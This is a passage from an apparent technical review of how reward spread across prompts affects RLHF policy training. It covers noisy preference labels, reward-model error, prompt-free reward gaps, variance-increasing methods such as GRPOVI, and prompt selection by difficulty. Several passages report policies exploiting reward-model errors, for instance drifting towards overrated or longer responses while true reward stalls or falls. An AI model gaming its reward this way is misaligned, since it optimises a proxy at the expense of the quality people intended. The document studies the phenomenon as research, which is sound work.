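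"Much better" probably doesn't mean the same amount of value on every prompt, either. Annotators can apply it to a poem that rhymes and to an answer that gives a safe dose, and both labels get a strength of 3. Strengths can differ by at most a factor of 3, while the stakes of real prompts differ by far more. The labels correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the helpfulness ratings that annotators gave the same responses, so they seem to measure how much more helpful one response is than the other, rather than how much is at stake.

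### Measuring value and noise separately

Fang and colleagues try to estimate the noise directly. Their reward model outputs two numbers for each response, a mean reward $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\omega$. The probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x,y_1)-\mu(x,y_2)}{\sqrt{\omega(x,y_1)^2+\omega(x,y_2)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Disagreement can now appear as a larger $\omega$ instead of a smaller difference in $\mu$. By itself this does not solve the problem, because multiplying every $\mu$ and $\omega$ by the same number changes no prediction.

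Their solution is to add two "anchor" labels for individual responses, which record whether a response is above a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the values at which $\Phi$ equals the probabilities of passing each threshold. Then

$$\omega=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad \mu=\tau_1+\omega z_1$$

With thresholds at −1 and 1, a response that passes the lower one 84% of the time and the higher one 16% of the time has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. At 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. Two thresholds are enough because there are only two unknowns, the mean and the standard deviation.

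With one 3-billion-parameter network trained on MultiPref, adding anchors raised the two-number model's accuracy on RewardBench from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%. The Bradley–Terry model's accuracy was 71.7%. The anchors also weakened the strong correlation between the estimated means and standard deviations.

However, the thresholds put value and noise on a common scale only if passing them means the same thing on every prompt. The researchers took the anchor labels from an existing reward model or from language-model judges, and set the thresholds from the distribution of those scores over the whole training set. If the existing reward model was fitted to comparisons, its scores already contain each prompt's unknown offset and noise scale. Language-model judges avoid this problem, but they rated the quality of responses, so an excellent poem and a correct dose can both pass the high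 threshold, even though getting the dose right matters much more.

Money is a more natural common scale, and it serves the same purpose here as bus fares do in travel surveys. Whitfill and Slocum tested it on 401 choices between two models that differed on only three prompts, so that annotators could say which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts annotators would pay selected the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on plain choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on amounts selected the preferred model 92% of the time and training on plain choices 33%. The plain-choice method had only one choice per prompt from each annotator, so it could not use log-odds estimated from many judges.

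These payments were hypothetical, and a price also depends on what the annotator notices. In one pair with a high price, the rejected answer to a question about data structures was just a spreadsheet error code, which anyone can see is a failure. An annotator who cannot tell which dose is right would probably offer little for the right one. A developer could separate correctness from importance by asking pharmacists which dose is right and patients how much a wrong dose would matter to them.

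## What sets the spread in trained reward models

A trained reward model only approximates the log-odds of people's choices, so its errors also contribute to the spread on a prompt, and these errors can be larger than the real differences between the responses.

### Quality, error and noise

The reward of a response has three parts:

$$r(x,y)=q(x,y)+e(x,y)+\xi$$

Here $q$ is the response's real quality, expressed in units of reward, so it already includes the effect of the annotators' noise scale. The systematic error $e$ is the same every time the reward model scores that response. The last part, $\xi$, is fresh noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, which changes with every scoring and doesn't depend on the response. The reward variance and the gradient are then

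$$s(x)^2=\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(q,e)+\sigma(x)^2$$

$$g(x)=\mathrm{Cov}(q,\phi)+\mathrm{Cov}(e,\phi)$$

Quality, systematic error and fresh noise all affect the spread, but only the first two affect the expected gradient. Systematic error pushes the policy towards overrated responses at every step, just as quality pushes it towards good ones. Fresh noise averages out and only makes the estimated gradient less precise. With $G$ sampled responses, it adds an error with standard deviation $\sigma(x)\,\tau(x)/\sqrt{G}$ along the gradient's direction.

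Take the case with two responses and one logit, where the policy gives each response half the time and the better one is really worth 1 more:

| Reward model | Reward spread | Expected gradient | Standard deviation of the gradient estimate, 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Overrates the worse response by 3 | 1.0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Correct, plus fresh noise with standard deviation 3 | 3.04 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

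In the second row, the policy moves towards the worse response until it produces almost nothing else. In the third row, the spread is six times as large as with the correct reward model, but the policy still moves towards the better response on average. Over 100 small updates, the expected gradients add up to 25 and the noise to about 3.75. This holds for unnormalized advantages, but dividing by the spread can magnify noise relative to other prompts.

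A language model that grades responses by sampling a verdict can give the same response different scores, whereas a reward model with fixed parameters gives it the same score each time. Careless labels can therefore cause systematic error even if the annotators' mistakes are random, because the reward model learns from the labels once and then keeps the same parameters throughout policy training.

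### Pairs that divide annotators

Reward gaps might show how far people agree, even if they don't measure stakes. Zhang and colleagues tested whether trained reward models give smaller gaps to pairs of responses that divide annotators. They used about 10,000 pairs from MultiPref, each compared directly by four annotators, and 12,000 from HelpSteer2, whose annotators rated each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5. They included the HelpSteer2 pairs that the public release had left out because of strong disagreement.

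A pair counted as divided if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every annotator saw a tie or had only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. The division was substantial in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, meaning that each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

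The researchers then trained Bradley–Terry reward models, based on an 8-billion-parameter language model, and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. For each pair, they used the model's rewards to calculate the probability that the higher-scoring response would be preferred, which is always at least 50%. The last column of the table gives the chance that a substantially divided pair has a smaller reward gap than a high-agreement pair.

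| Dataset and labels | Implied probability, agreed pairs | Implied probability, tied pairs | Chance that a divided pair has the smaller gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, majority label | 79% | 66% | 46% |
| MultiPref, every label | 67% | 58% | 44% |
| HelpSteer2, majority label | 75% | 67% | 48% |
| HelpSteer2, every label | 72% | 63% | 49% |

The reward models separated agreement from ties. A probability of 79% corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.3, and 66% to about 0.7. But they did not separate agreement from division, as the last column shows (guessing would give 50%). Reward models that predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings directly behaved similarly. When trained on combined labels, they gave average gaps of 1.57 points to agreed pairs, 0.86 to tied pairs, 1.22 to all divided pairs and 1.34 to substantially divided ones.

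Majority labels explain part of this because they hide dissent. Training on every label, which preserves dissent, reduced the gaps on divided pairs, but also on agreed and tied pairs. The network must also predict from the text alone whether a pair will divide people. *Beyond the Binary*, a paper on preference tuning, describes two kinds of pairs that users disagree on, responses to a prompt with several correct answers and responses that paraphrase each other. Paraphrases would probably get similar scores, but two correct answers can differ greatly in length and style. A network that has learned to reward detail may score one much higher even if 40% of people prefer the other.

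Disagreement is partly predictable from the text. Like Fang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model that outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each response. It treats a difference of less than 0.5 between two responses as a tie, up to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. By comparing the difference in means with the standard deviations, they ranked a divided pair as more divisive than a high-agreement one 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. The new model picked the preferred response about as often as ordinary reward models did. So the labels contained some information about disagreement that a single score per response did not capture.

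These results are for pairs of responses, but they bear on the spread because it depends on the reward gaps between pairs of the policy's responses. If those responses resemble the pairs in the datasets, a prompt that divides people over style can have as large a spread as one on which they agree. Spread is then only a weak guide to agreement, because it may distinguish prompts where one response is clearly better from those where the responses are equally good, but not from those where people want different things.

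### Responses with similar representations

How different two responses are in the network's internal representation also affects their reward gap. The final layer of a reward model usually computes

$$r(x,y)=w\cdot h(x,y)+b$$

where $h$ is a list of numbers that represents the prompt and response together, $w$ is a list of learned weights and $b$ is a constant. The reward gap between two responses is therefore at most the length of $w$ times the distance between their representations. If all the policy's responses to a prompt have nearly the same representation, the spread has to be small unless the weights are very large.

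Training on comparisons makes this worse. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, derive how strongly one pair changes the reward model under the Bradley–Terry loss $L$. If $P$ is the probability that the model currently assigns to people's actual choice, and $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the representations of the chosen and rejected responses, then

$$\|\nabla L\|\le(1-P)\,k\,\|h_1-h_2\|$$

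The factor $1-P$ is the prediction error, which should determine the size of the update. The constant $k$ depends on the network. For the final layer alone, the relation is exact and $k$ is 1. For the layers below it, the bound assumes that changes in the parameters have similar effects on responses with similar representations.

A step on the final layer changes $w$ in proportion to the distance between a pair's representations, and that change affects the gap in proportion to the same distance, so the step widens the gap in proportion to the distance squared. If annotators agree unanimously on two pairs, only the final layer learns, and the pairs don't affect each other, then after 100 units of training time the gap reaches 4.6 for a pair whose representations are 1 unit apart and 3.1 for a pair whose representations are half a unit apart.

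Xie and colleagues tested whether distance matters separately from error by grouping pairs with nearly the same prediction error. Within each group, pairs with more distant representations had larger gradients. Among the RewardBench categories, reasoning pairs had the closest representations and the smallest gradients, while chat and safety pairs were farther apart. In their safety example, one response refuses a harmful request and the other answers it, so the texts have little in common. In their reasoning example, two programs are nearly identical, but one contains a logical error that makes it useless.

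The drug-dose question could have the same problem, since its right and wrong answers may differ by a single digit, while two birthday poems can differ in every line. The reward model might then learn only a small gap between the dose answers, even if pharmacists provided all the labels.

As a remedy, Xie and colleagues divide each pair's loss by the distance between the representations of its two responses, relative to a running average of that distance. This improved accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning category by more than 5%, which suggests that weak updates had been limiting learning on similar pairs. Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the reward gaps, so it is unclear how much the method would change how learning is divided among prompts in policy training.

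### Reward gaps after a change of prompt

A reward gap can reflect the stakes of a prompt only if it depends on the prompt. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a public reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, on two datasets it was trained on. They kept each pair of responses but replaced the prompt with others drawn at random from the same dataset. The reward gaps stayed centred on their original values.

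This can happen because a training set usually contains each pair of responses only once, with a single prompt. The network can then reduce its loss by scoring the responses alone, without learning whether they answer the question. Mao and colleagues split the gap between two responses into a prompt-free part, which is the same for every prompt, and a prompt-related part, which is the remainder. If $\Delta r(x)$ is the gap under prompt $x$, the prompt-free part is the number $c$ that satisfies

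$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\Delta r(x)-c)}}\right]=\frac12$$

The average gives more weight to prompts that are more likely to produce those two responses. It falls steadily as $c$ rises, so a program can find $c$ by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. For example, if the gap is 3, 2 and 1 under three equally likely prompts, the prompt-free part is 2 and the prompt-related parts are 1, 0 and −1. Removing the prompt-free part leaves the reward model with no overall preference between the two responses when the prompt is ignored.

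A prompt-free gap can be correct, as with the garbled joke, which would be a bad response to any request. But it can also come from a bias towards long answers, which would widen the spread on any prompt where the policy's answers vary in length. Responses reveal something about the topic, so a network could in principle give larger gaps to text about medicines without reading the prompt. It still couldn't identify the right dose if that depended on the patient's age or weight, which only the prompt contains.

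Mao and colleagues treat large prompt-free gaps as prejudice. They train the reward model first on pairs with small prompt-free gaps and save the others for later. They report that this improved the reward model's performance on unfamiliar data and the policies trained with it.

### The choice of training comparisons

A developer's choice of training data for the reward model can change the spread even when the underlying preferences stay the same. Razin and colleagues show this in their 2025 paper with simulated preferences. In place of human judgments, they used scores from an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward and relabelled UltraFeedback, a standard collection of prompts and responses, to match. About 33,000 examples were available for training reward models, and another 8,300 supplied prompts for policy training. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion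 parameters, after supervised training on a different dataset.

The researchers trained five reward models with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, varying the share of prompts whose comparisons were on-policy, meaning that both responses came from the initial policy. The other comparisons used responses from UltraFeedback. They made a sixth reward model by multiplying the true reward by 0.001 on half of the policy-training prompts. This leaves the order of the responses unchanged, so the model is perfectly accurate, but it almost eliminates the spread on those prompts.

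To put the reward models on one scale, Razin and colleagues sampled ten responses to each of 500 prompts. For each reward model, they subtracted the mean of all 5,000 rewards and divided by their standard deviation. Like batch normalization, this preserves the differences in spread between prompts.

| Reward model | Mean reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
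|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| 75% on-policy | 0.616 | 66% | 73% |
| 50% on-policy | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| 25% on-policy | 0.438 | 62% | 75% |
| 0% on-policy | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Moving from no on-policy comparisons to only on-policy ones doubled the mean variance, but raised accuracy on the policy's responses by only seven percentage points. A likely reason is that a reward model trained on comparisons between the policy's own responses learns to separate those responses, while training on comparisons between other texts may lead it to learn distinctions that rarely arise in what the policy writes. Another experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers first trained a smaller policy on UltraFeedback responses, which made its own responses more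 like them, the mean variance stayed between 0.69 and 0.76 for all five reward models.

All five trained reward models have a higher variance in the table than the true reward, but this doesn't show that they exaggerate differences in quality, because the table measures variance relative to each model's total. Rescaling sets the total variance of each model's rewards to about 1, which is the sum of the variance within prompts and the variance of the prompts' mean rewards. A value of 0.630 therefore means that about 63% of the total lies within prompts. For the true reward, 26% lies within prompts and 74% comes from differences between prompts' means. Those means include the prompts' offsets, so a reward model whose offsets vary more gets a larger divisor and a smaller measured variance. The five trained models also had a small penalty that favours rewards centred on zero, which probably reduced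 their offsets.

The spread also depends on the policy. The public reward model RM-Gemma-2B had a mean variance of 0.644 on responses from a version of the language model Llama-3.2-1B that the researchers had trained on UltraFeedback, and 0.336 on responses from Meta's own instruction-tuned version. Three other reward models showed a similar drop. The prompts and reward models were the same, so the lower variance must come from the responses.

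### Average spread and progress in training

Razin and colleagues then trained the policy with each reward model using RLOO, a policy-gradient method. RLOO samples several responses to a prompt and subtracts a baseline from each response's reward, namely the mean reward of the other responses. It doesn't divide the result by the prompt's reward spread. The researchers sampled two responses per prompt, so each response's baseline was the other's reward.

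Across the six reward models, mean reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the rise after one epoch in the reward used for training, and at 0.83 with the rise in the true reward. Accuracy on the policy's responses correlated at −0.28 with the rise in the true reward, while an average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with it, at 0.94. These correlations are based on only six points, including the artificial model with shrunken rewards, which has perfect accuracy and very low variance.

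Four further experiments used a 1-billion-parameter policy:

| Experiment | Correlation of variance with rise in trained reward | Correlation of variance with rise in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2.8-billion-parameter policy | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Smaller policy | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| Smaller policy, reward models rescaled to equal mean variance | 0.94 | 0.28 |
| Smaller policy, different true reward | 0.89 | 0.39 |
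| Smaller policy, first trained on UltraFeedback | 0.66 | 0.26 |

The link with the trained reward is fairly consistent, but the link with the true reward is much weaker outside the original experiment. Systematic error would produce this pattern, because a reward model with wide gaps between its scores quickly moves the policy towards the responses it scores highly, including those it overrates.

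The experiment with equal mean variance complicates the explanation. Every reward model in it began policy training with the same mean variance, so the correlations in that row use the variances measured before the extra rescaling. Some reward models still led to faster progress, which their equal mean variance can't explain. The difference might come from how the variance was divided among the prompts, or from the units in which the researchers measured the rise in the trained reward.

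Among the public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B is a clearer example of a large spread that helped little. It had the highest variance of four models on every policy. When Razin and colleagues used it to train Pythia-2.8B, the reward it assigned rose by 0.58, but the true reward rose by only 0.09. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B had almost the same variance (0.52 compared with 0.54). The reward it assigned rose by half as much, yet the true reward rose by 0.17. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B ranked 74% of pairs of the policy's responses correctly, compared with 64% for RM-Gemma-2B.

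Training on the perfectly accurate model with shrunken rewards raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, even training directly on the full true reward was slower than training on one of the learned reward models. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell, as the policy began to exploit their errors.

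Two theorems in the paper describe the same trade-off. The first shows that the time needed to raise the expected reward on any one prompt by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the initial reward variance averaged over all training prompts. Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this minimum time. The second shows that, for a simplified policy with a separate logit for every response, a perfectly accurate reward model can make learning arbitrarily slow, while one that ranks nearly every pair of responses wrongly can make it fast. The inaccurate model only needs to give one good response a much higher reward than all the others, because the policy then moves to that response and the order of the rest hardly matters.

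All these correlations compare reward models by their variance averaged over prompts. A reward model with higher average variance tends to change the policy faster, but this doesn't show that, under a single reward model, the prompts with more variance matter more or improve more. The average could be high because the reward model separates responses well on important prompts, or because it gives very different scores to slightly different birthday poems.

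The model with shrunken rewards comes closest to testing individual prompts, because it shrinks the rewards on half of them without changing the order of responses. Its mean variance is 0.111, but half the prompts have almost none, so the others must average about 0.22, close to the 0.256 of the full true reward. The slow progress therefore probably came from half the prompts contributing almost nothing, rather than from a moderate loss of variance on all of them. But the published results average over both halves, so they don't show how far the policy fell behind on the prompts with shrunken rewards or how much it learned about them from the rest.

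None of the studies in this section compares a prompt's reward spread with independent ratings of its stakes. A study could do this by measuring the spread on several hundred prompts under one reward model and asking people with relevant knowledge how much harm a bad answer to each prompt would do. It would also need to record how much the policy's responses to each prompt differed in quality.

### Widening the spread with a formula

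A developer can also increase the spread without learning anything new about the responses. Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, propose this as a way to speed up training, citing the finding by Razin and colleagues. Their method, GRPOVI, replaces the rewards $r_1\ge r_2\ge\dots\ge r_n$ in a group with new rewards $z_1\ge z_2\ge\dots\ge z_n$ that

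$$\text{maximize }\sum_i p_i z_i^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i p_i z_i=\sum_i p_i r_i,\qquad a\le z_i\le b$$

Here $p_i$ is the initial policy's probability of response $i$, rescaled so that the group's probabilities sum to 1, and $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest rewards allowed. The method keeps the mean and never reverses the order of two responses, though it can make them equal. Yang and colleagues prove that the best solution has at most three different values. Some of the top responses get $b$, some of the bottom ones get $a$, and any in between share one value.

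Consider prompts A and B from the first section, whose spreads differ by a factor of 7.5. Suppose that all responses are equally likely and that rewards may range from −10 to 10:

| | Original rewards | Spread | New rewards | New spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 2.00, 1.25, −0.25, −1.00 | 1.19 | 10, 10, −8, −10 | 9.5 |
| Prompt B | 5.40, 5.30, 5.10, 5.00 | 0.16 | 10, 10, 10, −9.2 | 8.3 |

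The new spreads are almost equal. The remaining difference comes mostly from where each prompt's mean lies within the allowed range, and that mean includes the prompt's arbitrary offset. For example, if B's original rewards were all 5.2 lower, the new rewards would be 10, 10, −10 and −10, and B's third response would be tied for worst instead of tied for best.

Yang and colleagues compared GRPOVI with standard GRPO on UltraFeedback prompts, using Pythia as the policy, ArmoRM as the true reward, and two public reward models. GRPOVI reached a higher true reward, averaged over four runs, after the same number of steps on both training and test prompts.

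The larger spread can't be the direct reason, because the GRPO formula in their paper normalizes rewards within each prompt. But normalization doesn't remove the change in pattern. Prompt B's advantages go from 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26 to 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73, so training now pushes mainly against the worst response and no longer distinguishes between the other three.

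## Whether prompts with larger spread have more to learn

A large spread in a prompt's rewards means that the policy already gives both better and worse responses, so training can shift probability towards the better ones. A developer can therefore defend unnormalized rewards as an efficient use of a limited training budget, without claiming that a prompt's spread reflects its stakes.

### One prompt over the course of training

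The argument works fairly well for a single prompt followed over time. Take the case with two possible responses and a reward gap of 1:

| Probability of better response | Room for improvement | Reward spread | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Once the probability of the better response passes 0.5, the gradient stays between half of the remaining room for improvement and all of it, so a shrinking gradient means that the policy has little left to learn. Before that point, the gradient grows while the room for improvement shrinks.

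Leng and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and logic problems with images. They scored each problem mainly by the variance of its pass-or-fail outcomes and tracked how the scores changed over intervals of 14 steps. Some problems' scores rose as their outcomes became more balanced, but later in training more problems fell from high scores to middling ones than rose.

Comparing different prompts is harder. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, explain why with two standard assumptions from optimization theory. They apply them to whole tasks, but the same reasoning covers single prompts. If $\Delta J(x)$ is the room for improvement, then

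$$2\mu(x)\le\frac{\|g(x)\|^2}{\Delta J(x)}\le 2\kappa(x)$$

Here $\kappa(x)$ is the largest curvature of the expected reward, and $\mu(x)$ sets how steep the slope must be at a given distance below the maximum. Both constants stay fixed for one task, so its squared gradient and its room for improvement tend to shrink together. Two tasks can have different constants, and then the one with the larger gradient may have less to gain. (The lower limit is an idealization. In the two-response case with a reward gap of $D$, the ratio is $D\,p^2(1-p)$, which approaches zero at both ends.)

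The scale of the rewards is one source of such differences. Multiplying all the rewards on a prompt by 10 multiplies its squared gradient by 100 and its room for improvement by 10, but doesn't change how far the policy's probabilities have to move.

Supervised training does not depend on the spread, so the GRUE experiments that used it offer a rough check of whether inputs with a larger spread have more to learn. On six of the seven datasets, an input's initial spread was only weakly related to its improvement under supervised training, so inputs with a larger spread seem to have had only slightly more to learn.

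### Large gradients and small gains across tasks

Wu and colleagues measured how gradient size relates to progress when one model trains on several tasks. They trained each of three instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B) on two mixtures. One combined programming contests (Code), a number puzzle (Countdown), mathematics problems (MATH) and questions about financial reports (FinQA). The other combined three mathematics datasets, DeepScaleR, MATH and the much easier Arithmetic. They sampled every task with equal probability. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, a wrong answer in the right format 0.1, and anything else 0.

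Sampling noise makes an estimated gradient longer on average than the true gradient. To correct for this, the researchers split each batch in two and took the dot product of the two halves' gradients, in which independent errors cancel on average. They measured gradients only in the network's last attention block to save computation.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, Code's squared gradient was up to 15 times that of MATH, and Arithmetic's was up to 33 times that of the other mathematics datasets. The gradients themselves were therefore up to about 3.9 and 5.7 times as long. Wu and colleagues also compared the average reward just before and just after several points in training. Code's gains were among the lowest of the four tasks. Arithmetic improved early, but in the second half of training it gained the least of the three mathematics datasets while still producing the largest gradients.

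They also tested whether a developer could benefit from drawing tasks with larger gradients more often, instead of drawing all tasks equally often. Every task had at least a 10% chance of being drawn. The table shows average test accuracy.

| Model | Four domains, equal sampling | Four domains, favouring large gradients | Mathematics, equal sampling | Mathematics, favouring large gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
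| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 50.5% | 63.3% | 64.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.0% | 60.5% | 69.7% | 66.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.6% | 46.1% | 55.6% | 55.2% |

The average fell in five of the six comparisons. In the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on Code rose by 1.5 points but accuracy on Countdown fell by 6. These differences may be partly chance. A milder version of the method, which sampled the tasks almost equally, still lowered Llama's four-domain average by 2.9 points. The test therefore shows no benefit from favouring large gradients, but it does not establish that doing so is harmful, nor do Wu and colleagues claim this.

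These runs used standard GRPO, which normalizes rewards within each prompt. This removes the spread from a prompt's gradient and leaves only the correlation and the sensitivity, though groups with no spread still contribute nothing. So gradients can be very unequal for reasons other than the spread, and the experiment does not directly test the weights that unnormalized rewards would produce.

A task's gradient is also an average over its prompts. Arithmetic problems are much alike, so their gradients may point the same way and add up, while the gradients of more varied problems may partly cancel. Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they found no consistent link between prompt length and gradient size. FinQA, with the longest prompts (about 1,160 tokens), and Arithmetic, with the shortest (about 105), both produced large gradients.

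Normalization could account for part of the mismatch between gradients and gains. Suppose a prompt has gradient $g$ and spread $s$. A small step of size $\eta$ along the normalized gradient $g/s$ raises the expected reward by about

$$\eta\,\frac{\|g\|^2}{s}=\eta\,s\,\Big\|\frac{g}{s}\Big\|^2$$

The gain is therefore the squared length of the normalized gradient multiplied by the spread. A problem with a 98% pass rate, close to the final accuracy on Arithmetic, has less than a third of the spread of a problem with a 60% pass rate, so it would gain less than a third as much reward if their normalized gradients were equally long. Without normalization, Arithmetic's gradients would have shrunk further as the model mastered it, which counts in favour of following the spread.

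Wu and colleagues also plotted gradient length against the average absolute value of a group's normalized advantages, which is proportional to the group's reward spread when rewards are pass-or-fail. Gradient length rose with this average within a task, but at the same average it differed greatly between tasks and was much larger for FinQA than for MATH.

### Pass-or-fail rewards and intermediate difficulty

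When every response earns either 1 or 0, the reward spread, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, depends only on the pass rate $p$ and is largest when $p$ is one half. Problems with a large spread are therefore of intermediate difficulty, and several training methods are designed to find such problems.

Leng and colleagues drew half of each batch at random and the other half according to a score that combined outcome variance with the diversity of the written solutions. With a 3-billion-parameter model, this raised the average over five benchmarks from 51.8 with ordinary GRPO to 52.9. Their ablations, which used fewer samples to estimate the scores, give less support to variance alone. Scoring by outcome variance alone gave an average of 51.2, scoring by diversity alone gave 51.0, and an 80–20 mix gave 52.3. Changing only how often the program refreshed the scores moved the average between 50.9 and 52.3, so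 the 1.1-point gain is no larger than the effect of a minor setting.

Besides relying on a doubtful assumption about gradient size, the theorem about progress per step requires a step small enough for each prompt and measures only the gain on that prompt. It therefore does not establish which prompts should dominate a shared update.

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more careful test of prompt selection. At each step, the researchers drew 24 mathematics problems and used the model's internal state to predict its chance of solving each one. They trained the model on the six problems with predictions nearest one half, plus two others chosen at random. They compared this method with ordinary GRPO after both had generated the same number of tokens, repeated the comparison with many random seeds, and fixed most of their hypotheses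 in advance.

On the main set of problems, selection raised the accuracy of two of six models, Qwen3-0.6B by 1.7 percentage points (54 seeds) and Qwen2.5-1.5B by 0.8 (60 seeds). Choosing at random from the same 24 candidates did not produce these gains, so they came from the program's choice of problems.

The usual explanation is that selection avoids groups in which all responses pass or all fail, since these have no reward spread. Singh and colleagues found that selection raised the share of mixed groups, those with both passes and failures, by 8 to 19 percentage points in every setting with the standard learning rate. But accuracy rose in only some of those settings, and not in the ones where the share rose most.

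The candidates' difficulty better predicted whether selection would help. Selection tended to help when the model was likely to fail on the average candidate, so that choosing problems with a predicted success rate near 0.5 meant choosing easier ones. This rule held in five of six tests planned in advance. In two of these, the researchers kept the model and the problems the same but aimed for a predicted success rate of 0.25 instead of 0.5, which lowered accuracy by 2.8 points on Qwen3-0.6B and 1.0 point on Qwen2.5-1.5B. A pass rate of 0.25 has a spread of 0.43, not far below the maximum of 0.50, and a pass rate of 0.75 has the same spread. So even with pass-or-fail rewards, the spread does not capture a difference between hard and easy problems that affects learning.

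The gains also came mostly from faster learning. In a longer experiment on Qwen3-0.6B, selection's lead shrank from 1.9 points to 0.5 when both methods had twice the budget. Doubling the learning rate of ordinary GRPO on that model improved results about as much as selection did.

*Beyond Variance* (2026) argues against choosing the problems with the most variance. It pairs a hard problem that the model sometimes solves with an easy one that it sometimes gets wrong, although both have less variance than a problem solved half the time. After training on one such pair per update, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a 22.2% chance of solving an AIME 2025 competition problem within eight attempts, compared with 16.8% after training on two problems chosen by variance.

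### Scores without a fixed gap or ceiling

A learned reward model removes the link between spread and difficulty, because the reward gap varies from prompt to prompt. A wide spread can mean that the policy succeeds about half the time, or that a rare response gets an extreme score. With pass-or-fail rewards, the mean is the pass rate, but learned rewards have an unknown offset for each prompt, so we can't tell these cases apart from the mean reward.

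Pass-or-fail rewards also have a ceiling, so the spread is zero when the policy solves a problem every time. Learned scores usually have no such limit. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 points for every extra 100 words, whatever they contain. If the policy's answers to a simple question are all correct but their lengths have a standard deviation of 200 words, the spread from length alone is 1 point. Training makes the answers longer, but the spread may not shrink, so the prompt can keep a large gradient even though the policy has nothing useful left to learn from it. This would fit Razin and colleagues' 2025 finding that the true reward sometimes fell late in training.

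Kim, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Tutor*, tested spread as a sign of learnability with graded scores. A language model gave each response up to 100 points based on a list of criteria for its prompt. Before each pass through the data, the method looked for prompts that had become too easy and added a further requirement to them. The average benchmark score was 42.5 when the method picked prompts whose rewards had a standard deviation below 3 points, 42.8 when it picked prompts at random, and 43.2 when it asked a language model whether two of the policy's responses differed in quality. The differences are small, but low spread was no better than chance at finding prompts that needed changing.

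Spread did carry some information about difficulty. Prompts that the language model judged too easy had an average standard deviation of 6.2, compared with 10.0 for the rest, and an average reward of 91, compared with 78. Part of the difference in spread may come from the limit of 100 points, since scores near the limit have little room to vary. A Bradley–Terry reward model has no such limit.

### Large reward gaps as a sign of poor prompts

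Some researchers treat a large difference in reward as a reason to discard a prompt. In *R.I.P*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) reason that a vague or confusing prompt leaves the model to guess what the user wants, so its responses vary widely in quality. They tested this with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of responses without a separate reinforcement learning stage.

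The researchers took 20,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, and sampled 64 responses to each from Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. The reward model ArmoRM scored the responses, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected responses of a training pair. The best version of the filter kept a prompt only if its rejected response was in the top half for reward and for length, and if the gap between the two rewards was in the bottom half. (One table in the paper prints the gap condition the other way round, which contradicts the text.)

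| Conditions for keeping a prompt | Prompts kept | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| Reward and length of rejected response | 6,762 | 57.1 | 42.3 | 45.5 |
| The same, plus a small reward gap | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |

The full filter improved results considerably, but the reward gap contributed little. On HelpSteer2, the best filter used only the length of the rejected response. Filtering by the gap alone did have an effect on WildChat, where training on the half of the prompts with smaller gaps gave an average validation reward of 0.185, compared with 0.180 for the half with larger gaps and 0.183 for all of them. Filtering by the rejected response's reward gave 0.188.

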